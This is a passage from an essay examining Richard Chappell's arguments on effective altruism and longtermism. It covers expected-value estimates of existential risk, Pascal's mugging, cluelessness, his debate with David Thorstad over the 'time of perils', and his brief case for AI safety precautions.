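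The paper contains almost no argument for prioritizing animals. Chappell defended the core claims for years before he started giving to shrimp welfare, which shows how far the priority of animals is from that core. In an interview about effective altruism with Jason Chen, released about a year after they recorded it, he mentioned that he hadn't personally supported the Shrimp Welfare Project. He had started supporting it by the time he wrote about the interview.

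On pandemics and AI, Chappell defends the value of future lives at length and cites work arguing that preventing catastrophes is worth the cost for people alive today. He leaves open what anyone should do about the risks. When a commenter doubted that the stakes were as large as longtermists think, he replied that astronomical stakes seemed credible to him, but that he didn't have much to add if the commenter didn't share that "substantive judgment" (*All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*).

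The economist Bryan Caplan's view of effective altruism depends on such a judgement. Veit (2026), in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, quotes him praising the movement's work on malaria and deworming, then arguing that the harm from its efforts to curtail AI will probably outweigh all the good it has done. Caplan apparently does not object to helping people effectively, but he thinks that AI is very promising and that effective altruists are wrong about the danger. If he is right about AI, someone could accept all of Chappell's core claims and still have reason to want the movement to shrink.

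Chappell would rather ask which way most people should move from where they are now. He thinks they should obviously be somewhat more impartial and pay more attention to numbers and cost-effectiveness, and he remembers liking the Chen interview because so much of it was about the world's need for more effective altruism. He admits that this answer isn't always decisive. It gives Maya's colleagues a good reason to start giving to malaria charities, but Caplan could agree with it and still not want any more money to go to AI risk.

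## Longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruists came to worry about AI partly because of longtermism, but Chappell's recorded interviews offer little evidence of his views on either. He listed "the concept of longtermism" among the topics of his From the Lotus World interview but didn't quote anything he said about it. WBUR's quotations from him and the descriptions of the Veit and Adelstein recordings are about other subjects, and the Hi-Phi Nation listing mentions extinction without indicating who raised it. Chappell may have discussed extinction or AI in any of these conversations, since a short description omits most of an hour-long conversation. The views below come from his posts and comments.

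### The argument

The longtermist case for reducing existential risk has four steps.

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. We can affect whether they exist and how well they live.
4. So reducing existential risk can be worth a great deal.

In *#18 David Thorstad*, the bioethics podcasters Pierson and Gibert give figures for the second step from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth may stay habitable for billions. The third step is harder, because nobody can trace the effects of most of what we do now over thousands of years. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent.

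Longtermists usually combine these steps by calculating expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. A donor who cares only about present people should prefer malaria charities, which save a life for about $5,000. But if our survival would lead to a trillion future people, the programme also adds ten million expected lives, and the cost falls to about $99 per life.

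The 1 in 100,000 is invented here, but longtermists use similar figures. Greaves and MacAskill suggested the same figure as a lower bound on a plausible credence that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of longtermism, quotes the passage in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025).

Chappell's own argument is more cautious. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an undated post, he imagines living near a nuclear power plant. He would put the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime below 1 in 1,000 and still want the plant to employ safety engineers. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, is around 0.1% to 5%, and he leans towards 1%.

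He reaches this conclusion by refusing to rely on any one way of estimating the risk. The fact that humanity has never wiped itself out might suggest that the risk is low, while the number of AI experts who are worried might suggest that it is high. To use invented numbers, if you give 90% of your credence to a model on which the risk is 0.1% and 10% to a model on which it is 10%, your overall estimate is about 1.1%. Almost all of that comes from the second model, even though you think it is probably wrong.

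Chappell admits that his figures are "basically made-up numbers" and that he hadn't yet read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on reducing such risks, but thinks 0.001% would be imprudently low. That is a little over $1 billion a year if we measure resources by world economic output.

### Creating happy people

Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neither good nor bad to create new happy people. If a couple decides not to have a child, no child misses out. On this view, only the 80,000 present lives in the example count, not the ten million future ones.

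Chappell defended the value of future lives at length in "Why Not Effective Altruism?", and his later posts contain two shorter replies. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he points to an argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing existential risk passes a cost-benefit test even if we count only people who already exist. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks governments should ignore existential risk, since rich countries often spend far more than $12,500 to save a life through safety rules. But it doesn't give a donor any reason to move money away from fighting malaria.

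Chappell gives the other reply in a footnote to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). He mostly assumes that each additional happy life adds value, but he allows that some readers may give extra weight to avoiding unacceptable outcomes such as early extinction. For them, raising the population beyond an acceptable level would be a "luxury benefit". Someone could therefore care a great deal about whether humanity continues without caring much whether there are ten billion people or twenty billion.

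Derek Parfit tested this attitude with a thought experiment comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. If future lives don't matter, the step from peace to the first war is by far the greater loss. Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was much worse, though he expected most people to disagree.

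Even people who disagree with Parfit have some reason to care about existential risks. These include catastrophes that humanity would survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would harm people who exist.

### Pascal's mugging

A stranger stops you in the street, claims to be a wizard, and offers to save a billion lives on another planet if you hand over your wallet. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so paying would save a thousandth of a life in expectation. He then raises his offer to a billion billion lives. If you keep the same probability, paying now saves a million lives in expectation, and it seems you should pay. Philosophers call this use of a vast payoff to outweigh a tiny probability Pascal's mugging. Critics worry that longtermists fall for the same reasoning when they appeal to the trillions of people who might live later.

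In a forum comment, Chappell says he is inclined to treat a mugger's astronomical stakes "as implying proportionately negligible probability". If the mugger multiplies his offer by a billion, you should divide the probability that he will deliver by a billion, so you can keep your wallet. This seems right, because anyone can name a larger number, and naming it is no evidence that the offer is real.

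The commenter he was answering wanted to treat the value of preventing extinction in much the same way. Chappell replied only that he found those stakes much more credible. He could have defended a figure of a trillion future people, since ten billion births a century would produce that many in ten thousand years, a short time for a species. But the argument gets weaker as the numbers grow, because figures such as the 10^52 future people some longtermists use depend on guesses about technologies nobody has built.

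A small probability also doesn't make a precaution foolish by itself. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a cyclist has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile ride, yet nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet. The hypothetical programme has ten times that chance of making the difference.

### Cluelessness

The objection from cluelessness is more radical. If a doctor saves a child, the child's great-grandchildren might include a tyrant, a scientist who cures a disease, or both. Small effects multiply, and perhaps after a few centuries we have no more reason to expect good than harm from the doctor's act. If the same is true of everything we do, the third step of the longtermist argument fails.

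Chappell distinguishes cluelessness from "epistemic difficulty". He thinks a question is difficult, but that we may be able to resolve it, when some people reasonably doubt an answer and others reasonably believe it. We are clueless only if we can't reasonably believe any answer. In his example, it is reasonable to think that whoever invented the paperclip increased the number of objects of that shape that exist over all of history. He thinks anyone who denies this must rely on standards so demanding that they would rule out almost every contestable belief, including every belief in philosophy. He thinks the same about arguments that we can't reasonably believe nuclear war to be bad.

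The paperclip is a convenient example, though, because inventing something people want to manufacture tends to lead directly to more of it. Longtermists need to know something closer to whether the paperclip made the world better over the next ten thousand years, and the sceptic's doubts about that look less silly. When a critic asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an imaginary "Anti-Richard" with the opposite judgements, he answered that no neutral procedure could settle it and that people have to judge the claims for themselves. That is fair, but it won't persuade a critic who has examined the claims and is still in doubt.

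His other reply again relies on spreading credence over several models. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that we are clueless and a 50% chance that avoiding nuclear war is good for the long-term future. The first possibility gives you no reason to act either way, so your decision depends only on the second. He therefore says in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that cluelessness "drops out".

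A commenter on that post objected that this works only if being clueless means assigning an expected value of exactly zero. We might instead be unable to narrow the expected value down. If it could be anything from −100 to +100, adding 5 for the optimistic model gives a range from −95 to +105, and we still can't tell whether to act.

In another exchange, Chappell used an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare that bears on this problem. In it, you can't choose between a holiday in the Alps and one at the beach, and adding $20 to either wouldn't settle it. Someone then randomly puts one ticket in each of two bags and adds $20 to the right-hand bag. Hare argues that you should take the right-hand bag, even though you know you would have no preference once you saw what was in each. So it can make sense to prefer an option now without expecting to prefer it when you know everything.

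But Hare's example depends on each ticket being equally likely to be in either bag. Someone who thinks we are clueless can deny that the distant effects of two policies are balanced like this, and the example doesn't show that they are.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the first step of the longtermist argument. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he told Haimes, host of the Into AI Safety podcast, that he sympathises with the idea that the future matters. He disputes the second and third steps, telling Pierson and Gibert that he doesn't think existential risk is very high, or that the work people fund to reduce it is particularly effective. He supports preparing for pandemics, but thinks that once we correct the longtermists' estimates, preventing malaria might do more good.

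Chappell argues that a high risk of extinction can make it less valuable to reduce that risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. If we removed all of this century's risk, we would be certain to survive this century and could still expect about four more after it, so we would gain one century.

The invented programme also does less good on these assumptions. At ten billion births a century, surviving this century leads on average to 40 billion future people instead of a trillion, so the programme adds 400,000 expected future lives instead of ten million. If we also count present people, each life costs about $2,100. That is still better than malaria charities, but the advantage is no longer large enough for us to ignore doubts about whether the programme works.

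Longtermists can avoid this result if we are living in a "time of perils", when the risk is unusually high but will fall to a very low level if we get through it. Chappell suggests the risk could fall this far if people spread so widely across the stars that no single disaster could reach them all, or if a safely designed AI became much better at preventing catastrophes than anyone is at causing them. He doesn't think either is the most likely future. If he had to guess, he would say the risk per century is already so low that humanity survives without them.

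Thorstad argued in a paper that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replied in October 2025 that this isn't enough, because "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the expected stakes high. He later called the mistake of picking the most likely model and calculating everything from it the "best model fallacy".

Chappell is right about the logic, but how much a 1% chance matters depends on how big the future might be. If you give 1% credence to a future with a trillion people and 99% to the constant risk of 20%, the expected number of future people rises only from 40 billion to about 50 billion. If that future contains a quadrillion people instead, the expected number rises to about 10 trillion. His argument therefore works only if the possible population is very large and its probability isn't negligible.

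Thorstad replied on 26 December 2025 that longtermists can't just assign a claim a 1% probability and carry on. He compares the time of perils with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols. The stakes would be enormous, but he thinks nobody should give the idea a probability near 1%. There are countless incompatible stories about the future, so most must have very low probabilities.

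The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In the versions that produce the largest estimates, existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, soon falls by four or five orders of magnitude, and then stays low for a million years or more. Thorstad doubts that this combination deserves a probability near 1%. He adds that longtermists can't keep replying to objections in this way, because the small probabilities multiply. If three independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

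Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and the 1% was an illustration for readers who already found it plausible. He didn't think the time of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils, and he objected to the idea that Thorstad's starting probabilities should stand until someone refutes them.

Another commenter, David Mathers, gave a better reason to treat the two stories differently. People generally want to avoid dying in disasters and will probably keep trying to prevent them, whereas hardly anyone will ever work towards compulsory carols. This makes a safer future more likely than a story someone made up at random, though it doesn't show that people will succeed in preventing disasters.

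An exchange in the comments on Chappell's October post also supports his position. A commenter argued that expecting a very long future requires absurd confidence about distant centuries, because the risk would have to keep halving, but later withdrew the objection. If the risk of extinction in the Nth century is about 1 in N, so that people in the fiftieth century still face a 2% risk, the expected length of the future is infinite. Believing this doesn't require wild overconfidence about any particular century, though one still needs a reason to expect the risk to fall at that rate.

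Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the risk is to fall and stay low. Thorstad thinks nobody has offered enough evidence to take that possibility seriously, while Chappell thinks it is likely enough to matter. Chappell cites Shulman's arguments for long-term stability but says he has nothing distinctive to add. He has shown that Thorstad can't refute him just by calling the possibility improbable, but he has done little to show that it isn't *extremely* improbable.

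### AI

Chappell applies the same reasoning to AI. On 8 January 2026, Chappell (2026) argued in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that humanity will sooner or later develop artificial superintelligence and that we can't be confident of surviving it for long. He thinks people could slowly lose control of their future even if progress is gradual. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

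Chappell says we should allow "at least a 1% chance" that superintelligence arrives within five years, but he doesn't estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If you accepted that 1% and thought there was a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would kill us, you would put the risk over those five years at 0.1%. The 1% he leans towards in *X-Risk Agnosticism* covers every existential risk over the whole century.

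A commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1%. Chappell answered that it is much more likely in a decade when AI has made extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. He thought it "incredible" to deny that the present is among the hundred greatest periods of computer science breakthroughs before superintelligence.

The commenter had also argued that researchers can't usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Chappell said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment. This leaves a gap in his argument, because a serious risk justifies spending money only if the spending might help. Thorstad thinks some of the effort has done harm. He told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying about extinction had caused a backlash against AI regulation in general, making it harder to pass rules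 on fraud and deepfake pornography.

Chappell leaves open what the precautions should be and says he is writing for people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all.
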